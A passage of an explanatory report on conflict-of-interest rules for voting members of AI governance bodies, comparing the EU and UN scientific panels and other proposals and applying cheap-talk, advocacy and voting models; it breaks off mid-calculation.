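# Conflict-of-interest exclusions for voting members of AI governance bodies

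## What a conflict-of-interest exclusion is and where it could apply

A conflict-of-interest exclusion is a rule that bars a class of people or states from being voting members of a public body because they stand to gain or lose too much from its decisions. Much of the experience with such rules comes from medicines, tobacco control, climate and arms control. For bodies that assess or govern artificial intelligence, the candidates for exclusion are private owners of AI computing hardware, lobbyists, and states that are building AI weapons.

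Suppose a panel of 60 experts must vote on whether a new AI model is dangerous. One of them owns shares in the company whose data centres host the model. If the panel finds the model dangerous, a regulator may restrict it, the company may lose the income from running it, and the shares may fall. The shareholder may also be the person on the panel who best understands how the model runs.

The European Union has a panel much like this one. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 experts to a Scientific Panel under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. A simple majority of members can send a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose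 model, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents involving models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

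The shareholder could probably sit on the panel described in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). Members may not work for, or have a contract with, a provider of AI systems or models, but this rule does not mention shares, and a company that only rents out hardware may not count as a provider. On a form attached to the call, applicants must declare any holding above €10,000, or above a 5% voting stake, in a company with an interest in the panel's field. Declaring a holding does not automatically disqualify them. Commission officials decide whether it is a conflict of interest and what to do if it is.

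### The definition

An influential definition comes from *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written in 2009 by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies. It defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence "professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest". The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve. On the imaginary panel, the primary interest is an accurate judgement about danger, made on behalf of the public, and the share price is a secondary interest.

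Most secondary interests are legitimate, and many are not financial, such as promotion, recognition, and favours to friends or students. The committee concentrated on money because it is easier to measure and compare, so officials can regulate it more fairly. But an expert who has spent ten years warning that AI models are dangerous, or assuring people that they are not, also has a reputation at stake in the vote, and that interest can't be given a threshold in euros. The Commission's form partly addresses this by asking about testimony given for interested organisations in the past five years, and about posts in which the applicant had to defend an opinion in the field.

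A shareholder has a conflict of interest whether or not the shares influence their judgment. People told they have a conflict often answer that others should look at their record or at the quality of the decision itself. The committee rejected both replies. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct a person's motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Those competent to judge the decision may be unable to do so until the damage has happened. Votes on dangerous models are especially hard to judge in hindsight, because it takes an accident to show that the panel wrongly cleared a model, and there may never be evidence that a model was taken off the market over a false alarm.

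Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee assessed severity by how likely undue influence is (the value of the interest, the closeness of the relationship, the member's freedom of judgement) and how much harm it could do (the importance of the duty, the reach of the decision, the degree of accountability). A €12,000 holding is small compared with a senior researcher's income, and one vote in 60 gives a member little power. The AI Office also reviews every alert it receives. But the procedure has no comparable review when an alert fails to win a majority, and a shareholder would prefer the alert to fail.

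Public-service rules often divide conflicts further. The OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguished three kinds in its guidelines for officials:

- In an actual conflict, an official has private interests that could improperly influence present duties. The shareholder voting on the hosted model is an example.
- In an apparent conflict, the interests seem able to influence the official but in fact cannot. A member who sold the shares last year, but whose name is still on an old register, would be in this position.
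- In a potential conflict, the interests would matter only if the official took on certain duties later. The shareholder is in this position for as long as the panel discusses other companies' models.

The National Academies committee disliked the contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts. It feared that people would take "actual" to mean that the member had already given in to temptation, and that a loose idea of appearances would allow charges based on uninformed suspicion. The first worry does not apply to the OECD's wording, because the OECD also treats an interest that has corrupted a decision as misconduct or abuse of office. The second is harder to answer. The Commission takes a middle course by counting interests that someone might "reasonably" perceive as compromising, which leaves officials to decide whose suspicions are reasonable.

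### The ladder of remedies

The weakest remedy is disclosure, in which the member declares the interest to the body or to the public. The OECD guidelines state explicitly that a declaration does not resolve a conflict. If members make one, it gives others the information they need to act. Until recently, AI researchers had little practice at disclosure. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) reports three explicit conflict-of-interest statements in more than 10,000 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019, although 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company.

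A recused member stays on the body but takes no part in any matter that involves the conflicting interest. The OECD recommends recusal for conflicts that are unlikely to recur often. It therefore suits a professor with one shareholding better than the head of a cloud company, who would need to withdraw from nearly every agenda item.

Recusal can also help the interest it is supposed to neutralise. An alert from the EU panel needs a majority of the members, and the regulation does not limit the count to those who vote. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. If five members recuse themselves, 31 of the other 55 must still vote yes, so the required share rises from 52% to 56%. A shareholder who steps aside therefore has the same effect on the result as one who votes no, unless the panel's rules of procedure adjust the count.

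Divestment removes the interest by having the member sell the shares or give up the outside post in order to serve. This is a modest sacrifice for a small investor, but the owner of a data-centre business would have to leave the business. Former jobs require a cooling-off period, a set time between leaving an employer with an interest in the body's work and joining the body. The Commission's call sets no such period. Candidates must be independent of AI providers when they apply and throughout their term, so someone who resigned from a provider a week before applying could qualify after declaring the old job.

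The two strongest remedies take away the vote. Under the milder one, the person may still speak. Observers have roughly this position under the European Commission's *horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016). The chair may let them join the discussion and offer expertise, but they cannot vote or help formulate the advice. Under full exclusion, the person has no seat. Either remedy can apply to a whole class of people in advance, without case-by-case review. Such a rule is easier to administer and harder to manipulate, but it also applies to people whose conflicts are trivial.

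A waiver, by contrast, is formal permission to take part despite a conflict, usually because the body needs what the person knows. The National Academies committee gave the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery and helps design its first clinical trial, because nobody else could make sure that doctors use it safely.

### Personal-capacity and representative members

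Everything so far assumes that the member owes the body an impartial judgement. Many members of public bodies do not. A personal-capacity member is there to give their own judgement, and for such a person an outside interest is a conflict. A representative member is there to speak for a state, a firm or a constituency, and pressing an interest is the job. The Commission's 2016 rules for its expert groups, which advise it on laws and policies, make the distinction explicit by sorting members into five types:

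- Type A members are individuals who serve in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest.
- Type B members are individuals who speak for an interest that several stakeholders share.
- Type C members are organisations, among them companies, charities, trade unions, universities, law firms and consultancies.
- Type D members are authorities of EU member states.
- Type E members are other public bodies, such as the authorities of non-EU countries and international organisations.

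Only Type A members must declare their interests. The Commission reasons that Type B and C members represent an interest that is already known, while Type D and E members express the views of their authorities. If officials find a conflict in a Type A applicant, they can reject the applicant, restrict what he or she does, or appoint the same person as a Type B member after consulting the stakeholders concerned. A shareholder appointed as a Type B member has a different duty but keeps the shares and gets a full vote, since expert groups that cannot reach consensus decide by a simple majority of all members.

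A conflict-of-interest rule gives no reason to bar a cloud company's delegate for arguing the company's case. The argument for barring the delegate has to be that the company would hold too much power over a decision about itself. Evidence that money biases judgement does little to support that argument, which is about who can carry or block a vote. Milder measures than exclusion could also limit the company's power. ALTER-EU's *How to improve troubled 'Expert Groups'* (2016) proposed balancing Type B and C seats between economic and non-economic interests. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* collects other options that international organisations have used, including weighted votes, supermajorities and separate chambers that must each approve a decision.

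Members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI served in their personal capacity and not for their organisations, according to the body's report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Serving in a personal capacity settles what members owe the body, but it does not change who pays their salaries.

### Why these three groups

A private compute owner is a person or firm that owns or controls large amounts of AI computing hardware, directly or through a stake in such a firm. The argument for excluding these owners is that a finding of danger, or a cap on the size of training runs, cuts demand for what they sell. The argument against is that the body loses expertise. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, issued in January 2026 by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns that the most competent people in a field often hold posts that look like conflicts, and rejects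 rigid rules in favour of case-by-case judgement.

Lobbyists are people whom a client or employer pays to influence public decisions, whether or not they appear on a register. They cannot easily give their own judgement, because someone else pays for their advocacy. But charities and trade unions also employ lobbyists, and a ban would deny them a say as well as companies. The European Commission requires registration rather than banning lobbyists from its expert groups. It appoints Type B and C members only if they, or the organisation that employs them, are on the EU's public register of lobbyists, and expels them if they stay off it for six months.

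The third group is states with a weaponisation programme, meaning an effort to develop or field AI as a weapon or part of one. Governments dispute what counts as such a programme. These states would be voting on limits to their own weapons. But if they were excluded, the body might write rules that bind only states with no such programme to give up.

A state member always represents the state's interests, and lobbyists represent others' interests for a living, so excluding either group limits power rather than addressing a conflict of interest. Compute owners may have a conflict of interest, like a professor who owns shares, or may be representatives, like a chief executive who sits on the body for the company. A single rule excluding all three groups therefore needs at least two justifications.

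### AI bodies by function and vote

How much an exclusion changes depends on what a body decides and whether it votes. The arrangements below cover the main functions.

| Function | Body | Who sits | Does it vote? | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | EU Scientific Panel | 60 personal-capacity experts | Yes, a majority of members for an alert | No, the AI Office decides what follows |
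| Advice | Commission expert groups | Types A to E | Only where consensus fails | No |
| Advice | AI for Good Global Commission | Company leaders, heads of state, officials | No voting procedure announced | No |
| Standards | Joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations | National standards bodies | Yes, one vote per participating country | Not unless a law or contract adopts the standard |
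| Binding rules | European Parliament and Council, which passed the AI Act | Elected members; national governments | Yes | Yes |

Other bodies fit the same scheme. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 researchers and its own conflict-of-interest rules, does scientific assessment. It released its first report on 1 July 2026, according to Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). The EU's Advisory Forum gives advice as a multi-stakeholder body, one in which different sectors take part together. Its 174 members come from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Industry therefore has a place in the Forum, while AI companies' employees cannot join the EU's Scientific Panel.

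Companies also have boards, with varying powers. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) contrasts Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, with a Microsoft committee that only advises. It also describes how Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Stricter membership rules would not have helped, because the company was free to act without consulting the board.

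No known AI body excludes all three groups. The EU Scientific Panel comes closest, though not very close. It excludes employees and contractors of AI providers, but it handles shareholdings through the declaration form and has no specific rule against lobbyists. States are excluded only because members must be individuals, and experts from countries with military AI programmes are eligible.

The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency convened in July 2026, follows the opposite principle. Its members include Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, alongside the presidents of Rwanda and Estonia, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The commission convenes leaders, examines questions and issues calls to action, according to its own *About the Commission*. Taking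 a vote away from the compute owners would change nothing there, because the benefit of membership is access. Also in July, more than 45 organisations and experts wrote to the agency to ask for strong representation of civil society and academia on the commission, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

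## What the founding texts of AI bodies require

The United Nations and the European Union each have a scientific panel of outside experts on AI, and both require the experts to declare their interests. The EU's rules also make officials responsible for managing conflicts and let them dismiss members, while the UN's rules require only the declaration.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members serve in their personal capacity for three years and publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain.

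Paragraph 2 requires candidates to make "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", whether financial, professional or personal, when they are nominated and, if they win a seat, "on an ongoing basis". Paragraph 3 allows at most two members "of the same nationality or affiliation" and bars employees of the UN system.

UN staff are therefore the only group that the resolution excludes outright. A technology company may have two employees on the panel, and Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Government advisers may serve too. One member, the University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* offered no pay, so most members presumably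 earn their living elsewhere.

The limit of two applies only when members are selected. If a member later moved to a company that already had two people on the panel, the resolution would require the member only to disclose the new job.

### From "encourages" to "requires"

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. The first draft, from March 2025, required experts to disclose interests that might affect their impartiality, according to *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a set of University of Oxford recommendations by Morse, Trager and Lall (2025). This requirement later became weaker, then stricter again.

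Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* "encourages" disclosure of "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". It puts no limit on who may serve. Revision 3 "requires" disclosure and drops the three adjectives. It also adds the bar on UN staff and a limit of two members per nationality. Revision 4, of 17 July 2025, applies the limit to affiliation instead of nationality, and the final resolution applies it to both.

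The drafts give no reasons for these changes. One plausible reason is that a compulsory duty needs limits. Diplomats can encourage candidates to report anything somebody might perceive as a conflict, but if this were required, no candidate could be sure they had complied.

Removing the adjectives matters in a few cases. The final text still covers interests that "may affect" impartiality, which includes most potential conflicts, but it does not clearly cover apparent ones. For example, a former shareholder whose name is still on an old register would have had a reason to mention it under revision 2 but could now leave it out.

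A larger weakness is that candidates disclose conflicts rather than interests under the resolution, so they must first decide for themselves whether they have a conflict. They would not have to make that decision if the form set a threshold, like the EU's €10,000 for shareholdings. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel describes the duty more broadly, as covering all interests that "could create" a conflict, and officials may apply it that way.

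Revision 3 also introduced a duty to publish contributions to the panel, but neither it nor the final resolution extends this duty to members' declarations. The revision encourages governments, foundations and the private sector to support the panel through voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", and the final resolution keeps the phrase. An AI company may therefore help to pay for the panel that assesses its products, as long as the contribution becomes public.

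### What the resolution leaves out

Suppose the shareholder from the imaginary EU vote applied to the UN panel. The nomination would list the shares. The Secretary-General recommends the 40 names to the General Assembly, so his staff could pass over the shareholder, but the resolution sets no test for doing so. If the shareholder won a seat and then bought more shares, they would have to disclose the purchase, but the resolution does not specify who would receive the disclosure or decide whether it matters.

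The shareholder could draft a chapter on data centres, because the resolution has no recusal rule. The public would have no right to see the declaration. If a journalist found that the shareholder had hidden the shares, the resolution would give nobody the power to remove the shareholder from the panel. Member states can still raise concerns about a conflict in the General Assembly. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The Assembly had no procedure for examining such concerns.

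Tony Oweke, who negotiated the resolution for a bloc of 134 developing countries, attributes its gaps to a dispute about governments, not companies. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a larger role in nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies. But the governments could not agree on operating principles in general, so they adopted a vague text to get the panel started.

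The comparable bodies for climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states, which adopts rules of procedure, including rules on conflicts of interest. The AI panel has no such plenary, and its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as apply them, with no guidance from the resolution.

A stricter rule would not have left seats empty. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the United Nations. But a stricter rule could have left the panel with less knowledge. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that only a handful of actors have trained the most advanced models, and people with direct experience of that work are likely to have worked for one of them.

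### How the panel handles conflicts in practice

At a General Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026, the EU's delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest, since many members had affiliations with large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The UN has posted an automatic transcript of the briefing, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

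Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, answered. She listed continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. She said members who are worried about undue influence raise it within the panel.

Most of these measures keep outsiders away from the deliberations. That helps against an employer who wants to see a draft, but does little about an interest a member already has. Disclosure to colleagues helps more, because they can then examine the member's arguments more carefully. Ressa did not mention recusal or anyone responsible for ruling on conflicts.

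Bengio's description of the drafting shows where a member's interests could affect the report. The panel split into seven working groups, on subjects such as economic implications and the science of AI. Members ranked the groups and chose where they could contribute most. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about the text. At the end, each member could sign off on the report or have a disagreement recorded in it, and nobody recorded one.

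No single member could veto the report under this procedure, so a member with a conflict could not have blocked a finding alone. But members could volunteer to draft findings that affected their own interests, and Bengio did not describe any check on that. Colleagues with access to every draft may have caught slanted passages. Readers have less information to judge by, because the published report represents a "broad consensus" that members need not endorse on every point, and it does not show who supported what.

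As of early December 2026, the panel has no publicly known rules of procedure. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest in September, after a press investigation into the panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The dispute over the panel's independence

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised these arrangements a week after the preliminary report came out, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They note that the report names its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. The report gives no amounts or conditions and includes no declarations by members.

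The critics do not think this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel, and they do not doubt the members' integrity. They object that the public has to take the panel's independence and its members' integrity on trust. They point out that the report focuses more on frontier AI and catastrophic risk than on the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research agendas of some of the panel's best-known members. This emphasis may be right, but the panel has not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership.

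Better declarations would do little about that complaint, because a member's research agenda is already public and would not appear on a form about shares and consultancies. The critics ask for a published method for choosing topics, which would help more. Declarations would help reveal the financial ties that biographies leave out.

Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling declarations:

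- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps the forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

They recommend full publication, a standing conflict-of-interest committee and recusal rules for the AI panel. The IPCC's practice suggests that a body can judge conflicts without publishing them, or publish them and leave readers to judge. The UN panel is not known to do either.

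The critics also want pooled funding, so that no government's money supports a particular product, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which is part of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, an office with its own policy aims. The UN partly addresses the concern about the secretariat, saying in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. For members' interests, the UN relies in the same FAQ on disclosure and on the fact that members serve in a personal capacity.

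It is unclear who could tighten the rules. Tucker and colleagues assign the conflict committee to the member states and the UN Secretariat. Oweke's reading of the resolution implies that the panel could create one itself, since its leaders have to write the rules of procedure. The resolution at least partly supports this reading, because it lets the panel set up working groups as needed and does not forbid a conflict policy. The panel may not be able to remove a member, however, because the General Assembly makes the appointments. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of reference at a review in its 82nd session, and the panel's next annual report is due before a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

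The article includes two disclosures of the kind its authors want from the panel. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

### The EU Scientific Panel

The European Commission's regulation on its Scientific Panel specifies much of what the UN resolution omits. It bans only those contracts with AI providers "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The qualification is necessary because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with a provider, but it leaves open to dispute whether the ban covers research grants, speaking fees and free access to models.

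The Commission's draft of October 2024 was stricter, making appointment conditional on the absence of any conflict of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The final text narrowed this to independence from providers. It does not bar someone who owns €12,000 in data-centre shares, but the draft probably would have.

The duty to declare covers perceived conflicts of interest, which the UN negotiators dropped, and the circumstances of close family members. Experts update their declarations before appointment and whenever their situation changes. The secretariat must publish the declarations and each expert's curriculum vitae on a Commission website, so a journalist or a rival company can look for omissions.

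Officials have several ways to act on what they read:

- The secretariat must "identify and manage potential conflicts of interests". The AI Office runs it jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.
- When the Commission chooses members for a task, it takes possible conflicts into account. A task can have a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors.
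- If the Commission also hires a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether this would affect any work the member is already doing for the panel. If so, another member takes over that work.
- If a member fails to declare an interest or takes a job with a provider, the AI Office may dismiss the member. The Commission can then appoint a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants.

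A member who declares a conflict, such as a shareholding, has complied with the rules, and the remedy is to give the related tasks to somebody else. This is an advantage over the UN panel, where members chose their own working groups.

The remedy does not apply to the panel's most important vote, however, which is on qualified alerts. Members may prepare an alert without an assignment from the Commission. The regulation does not require a member with an interest in the model to stay out of the preparation or the vote. It leaves both to rules of procedure, which the panel adopts by simple majority in agreement with the secretariat and must publish. Those rules must implement the principle of independence, so they could include recusal.

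They must also cover voting, "including through silence procedure". Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless enough members object before a deadline. If the panel used one for alerts, stepping aside would no longer have the same effect as voting no. It is doubtful that this procedure would meet the requirement of a simple majority of members, since silence is weak evidence that 31 people support an alert.

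Conflicts matter less when the panel seeks information from a model's developer. A rapporteur can ask the Commission to demand the information if a third of the members agree. On a panel of 60, 30 members can stop an alert by withholding their support, but it takes 41 to stop a request for information. The AI Office can still refuse the request. Before members receive the developer's data, they must declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose, which matters if one of them owns shares in a competitor.

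The AI Office receives the panel's alerts and can dismiss the members who send them. Article 68 of the AI Act bars members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone and requires the Office to actively manage and prevent conflicts of interest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An Office under political pressure to leave a company alone could use a minor omission on a form to dismiss a troublesome expert. Publication offers some protection, because outsiders could compare the omission with those of members who stayed. An independent committee would offer better protection, but neither panel has one.

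### Bodies where interests have a seat

The EU's Advisory Forum, by contrast, includes industry members. The AI Act created it alongside the Scientific Panel to provide technical expertise and advice to the Commission and the AI Board. The division between the two bodies works if officials treat the Forum's advice as the view of interested parties and the panel's as an independent assessment. Companies then have a recognised place to object to a proposal and less reason to try to influence the scientists.

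The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. An Expert Advisory Panel advises him. Its members come from 30 countries and include government nominees, and the EU, the OECD and the UN also have representatives on it. A separate document sets out principles and procedures. The summary of that document on the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) lists openness, transparency, inclusion of diverse expertise and evaluation based on evidence. It also provides for dissenting views to appear in the report, but does not mention members' interests.

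A conflict-of-interest rule would be of limited use for the government nominees, who are there because of their connection to a state. It would be more useful for the chair and the writers, who decide what the report concludes. Participants can record dissent, which offers some protection against bias in the chair and writers, but only if another participant notices the bias and is willing to object in print.

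### The Oxford proposal

Morse and colleagues tried to combine independent scientists, companies and governments in one institution, and to give each a different kind of power. They published their plan for the UN panel in April 2025, while diplomats were still negotiating. It has these parts:

- An expert committee of 15 to 20 people writes the annual report. It includes nobody with direct ties to industry or government.
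- Four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each supply the committee with reports. Up to three members of each group may have ties to industry.
- An industry council, with large and small companies, meets the committee at least three times a year and comments on drafts. Civil society has a council of its own.
- An advisory council of 40 states approves the experts and the final report.

A footnote excludes from the expert committee anyone who currently works for a government or the private sector, or who earns significant sums from either as a consultant. Former employees are eligible with no cooling-off period, as on the EU panel.

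The footnote is also broader than it needs to be, because a strict reading could exclude professors at public universities, who are government employees in many countries. But it omits shareholders, which makes it too narrow. Elsewhere the proposal refers to "significant indirect ties", which could include a large shareholding, but it does not define them further.

Three tied experts make up between 15% and 20% of a working group, too few to win a vote. But the working groups are supposed to decide by consensus, so a single member could hold up a report. The proposal reduces this risk by asking the groups to include all credible positions instead of settling on one. A tied expert would then have little reason to block the report, but would have some reason to insist that a convenient view is credible. The expert committee, which has no tied members, must approve each group's report by a two-thirds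 majority.

The industry council has less power. It can add a footnote to the annual report only if its members agree unanimously. Large developers and the small firms that depend on them will often disagree, so footnotes would probably be rare. Morse and colleagues argue that companies know more than anyone else about AI's capabilities and risks, and may share more of that information through regular meetings. They cite similar forums in health, climate and financial regulation but give no evidence that companies reveal more in them.

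The plan gives governments much more influence than companies. Government employees cannot join the expert committee, but the council of states can change the wording of the committee's report by a two-thirds majority (27 of 40), and any state can add a dissenting footnote. This keeps government influence out of the drafting but allows it at the end, in a form the public can see. The plan would also make it a norm for the leading AI countries to sit on the council, on the grounds that the panel would lose credibility without them.

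The General Assembly adopted almost none of the Oxford plan. It created a single panel with no separate core, no limit on industry ties and no industry council. Company employees can be full members, and the panel "may also consult informally with external experts". Under the Oxford plan, the panel members who work at technology firms could have served in working groups but not on the committee that writes the annual report.

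### The rules side by side

| Body | Who cannot serve | What members disclose | Who judges | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN staff; a third person of the same nationality or affiliation | All conflicts of interest, at nomination and afterwards, with no duty to publish | The resolution names nobody | No provision |
| EU Scientific Panel | Employees of AI providers; people with contracts that could affect their independence | Interests that compromise independence or could reasonably seem to, including relatives' circumstances; public | The secretariat, which the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run | The AI Office may dismiss the member |
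| *International AI Safety Report* | No bar in the government's summary | No duty in the summary | The summary names nobody | No provision in the summary |
| Oxford proposal, expert committee | Current employees of governments or the private sector; well-paid consultants to either | Financial, professional and personal interests, as in the UN's first draft | The UN's digital technology office screens applicants; a council of 40 states approves them | No provision |
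| Oxford proposal, working groups | A fourth expert with industry ties in any group | No separate rule | The expert committee, which appoints the members | No provision |

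## Models and laboratory experiments on biased members

Neither founding text bars members who have declared a conflict from voting. Whether they should depends on how much an interest distorts what members say and how they vote, and on whether declaring the interest reduces that distortion. Economists have modelled the distortion, and psychologists have studied both the distortion and the effect of declarations in the laboratory, mostly with small sums of money.

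### What an interested adviser can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an adviser who knows something a decision-maker does not. The adviser sends a message, the decision-maker acts on it, and the action affects both. The adviser faces no penalty for lying, the decision-maker cannot check the message, and both know how far their interests differ. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser will, in effect, report only a range within which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the best available report conveys more when the two sides' interests are closer.

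Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger. The adviser owns shares in the company that hosts the model and wants restrictions 0.1 milder. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual restrictions and the ones they want. If the regulator took the adviser's figures at face value, the adviser would report 0.6 when the danger was 0.7. A regulator who knew this would add 0.1 to every figure, the adviser would then subtract more, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

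The adviser can still give a credible report if it is vaguer, saying "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The regulator responds to "low" with restrictions of 0.35 and to "high" with restrictions of 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the adviser wants restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both levels. The adviser therefore prefers to say "low" below that point and "high" above it, and has no reason to lie.

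This one-word report removes 63% of the regulator's uncertainty, measured as variance. If the gap between the two sides were only 0.05, the adviser could credibly distinguish three levels of danger. At 0.25 or more, nothing the adviser said would carry any information. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that an adviser can reveal everything when the two sides' interests are identical and nothing when they are directly opposed, with a good deal of room for useful but coarse advice in between. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such coarse reports exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

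The model gives a stronger reason to take away an interested member's vote than to stop listening to them. A regulator who knows about the shares can discount what the shareholder says, or at worst ignore it, but a vote counts in full whatever the motive behind it.

The regulator can discount the advice in this way only if it knows the adviser's incentives, and disclosure rules exist for cases where it does not. Cain, whose doctoral dissertation includes some of the experiments below, points out that Crawford and Sobel did not examine such cases.

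### What opposed advocates can find

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, modelled how evidence is found before it is reported, when searching takes effort that the decision-maker cannot observe. In their model, which assumes that an organisation can reward investigators only according to the decision it reaches, two advocates for opposite causes can be cheaper and more thorough than one neutral investigator.

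Suppose evidence may exist for restricting a model, and separate evidence for relaxing the rules on it. A search for either costs €1,000 in effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If only one side's evidence turns up, that side wins. If both or neither turn up, the rules stay as they are.

A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the rules change has little reason to search twice. One search changes the rules 40% of the time, and two searches do so 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence from the second may cancel evidence from the first. The bonus must be €12,500 for the extra eight percentage points to justify €1,000 of effort on the second search. The investigator then earns €6,000 on average for €2,000 of work. An investigator who had already found evidence on one side would also be tempted to hide anything that favoured the other.

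In another arrangement, two advocates do one search each, and the organisation pays each only if their own side wins. Searching raises an advocate's chance of winning from zero to 24% (0.4 × 0.6), so a bonus of about €4,170 gives each an average of €1,000, which just covers the effort. The organisation gets both searches for an average of €2,000.

A cloud company and a safety charity would not need the bonus, because each already cares how an AI body decides. This is the best theoretical argument for giving interested parties a place in the proceedings, but a much weaker one for giving them a vote, since in the model somebody else makes the decision. The model also assumes that both sides can search for evidence equally well. The charity may have no access to the AI model's weights or the data centre's records, in which case only the company could argue its case effectively.

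The two theories also make different assumptions about evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of communication into those in which advisers can lie freely and those in which they can withhold evidence but not falsify it. Crawford and Sobel's model is of the first kind, while the case for advocates is strongest when evidence cannot be falsified. A compute owner who gives the panel results from tests it can rerun is therefore more useful than one who assures colleagues that a model is harmless.

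*Expert Captured Democracies*, by Chakraborty, Ghosh and Roy, models a biased expert who speaks publicly before voters choose between two parties. When the expert endorses a party, the parties compete to serve the expert's interests, which leaves voters worse off. If the expert instead argues for a policy, policies respond better to the facts and voters benefit. A combination of the two is often better than either alone. The parallel with panels is loose because panel members do not run for office, but here too a biased expert does less damage by arguing for a policy than by influencing who wins.

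### A vote among nine members

Votes add a problem that neither model covers, because several members may share an interest. Take a panel of nine who must decide whether a model is dangerous. Each is right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(9, *k*) × 0.65^*k* × 0.35^(9−*k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. The majority is right if *k* is five or more:

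0.219 + 0.272 + 0.216 + 0.100 + 0.021 = 0.828

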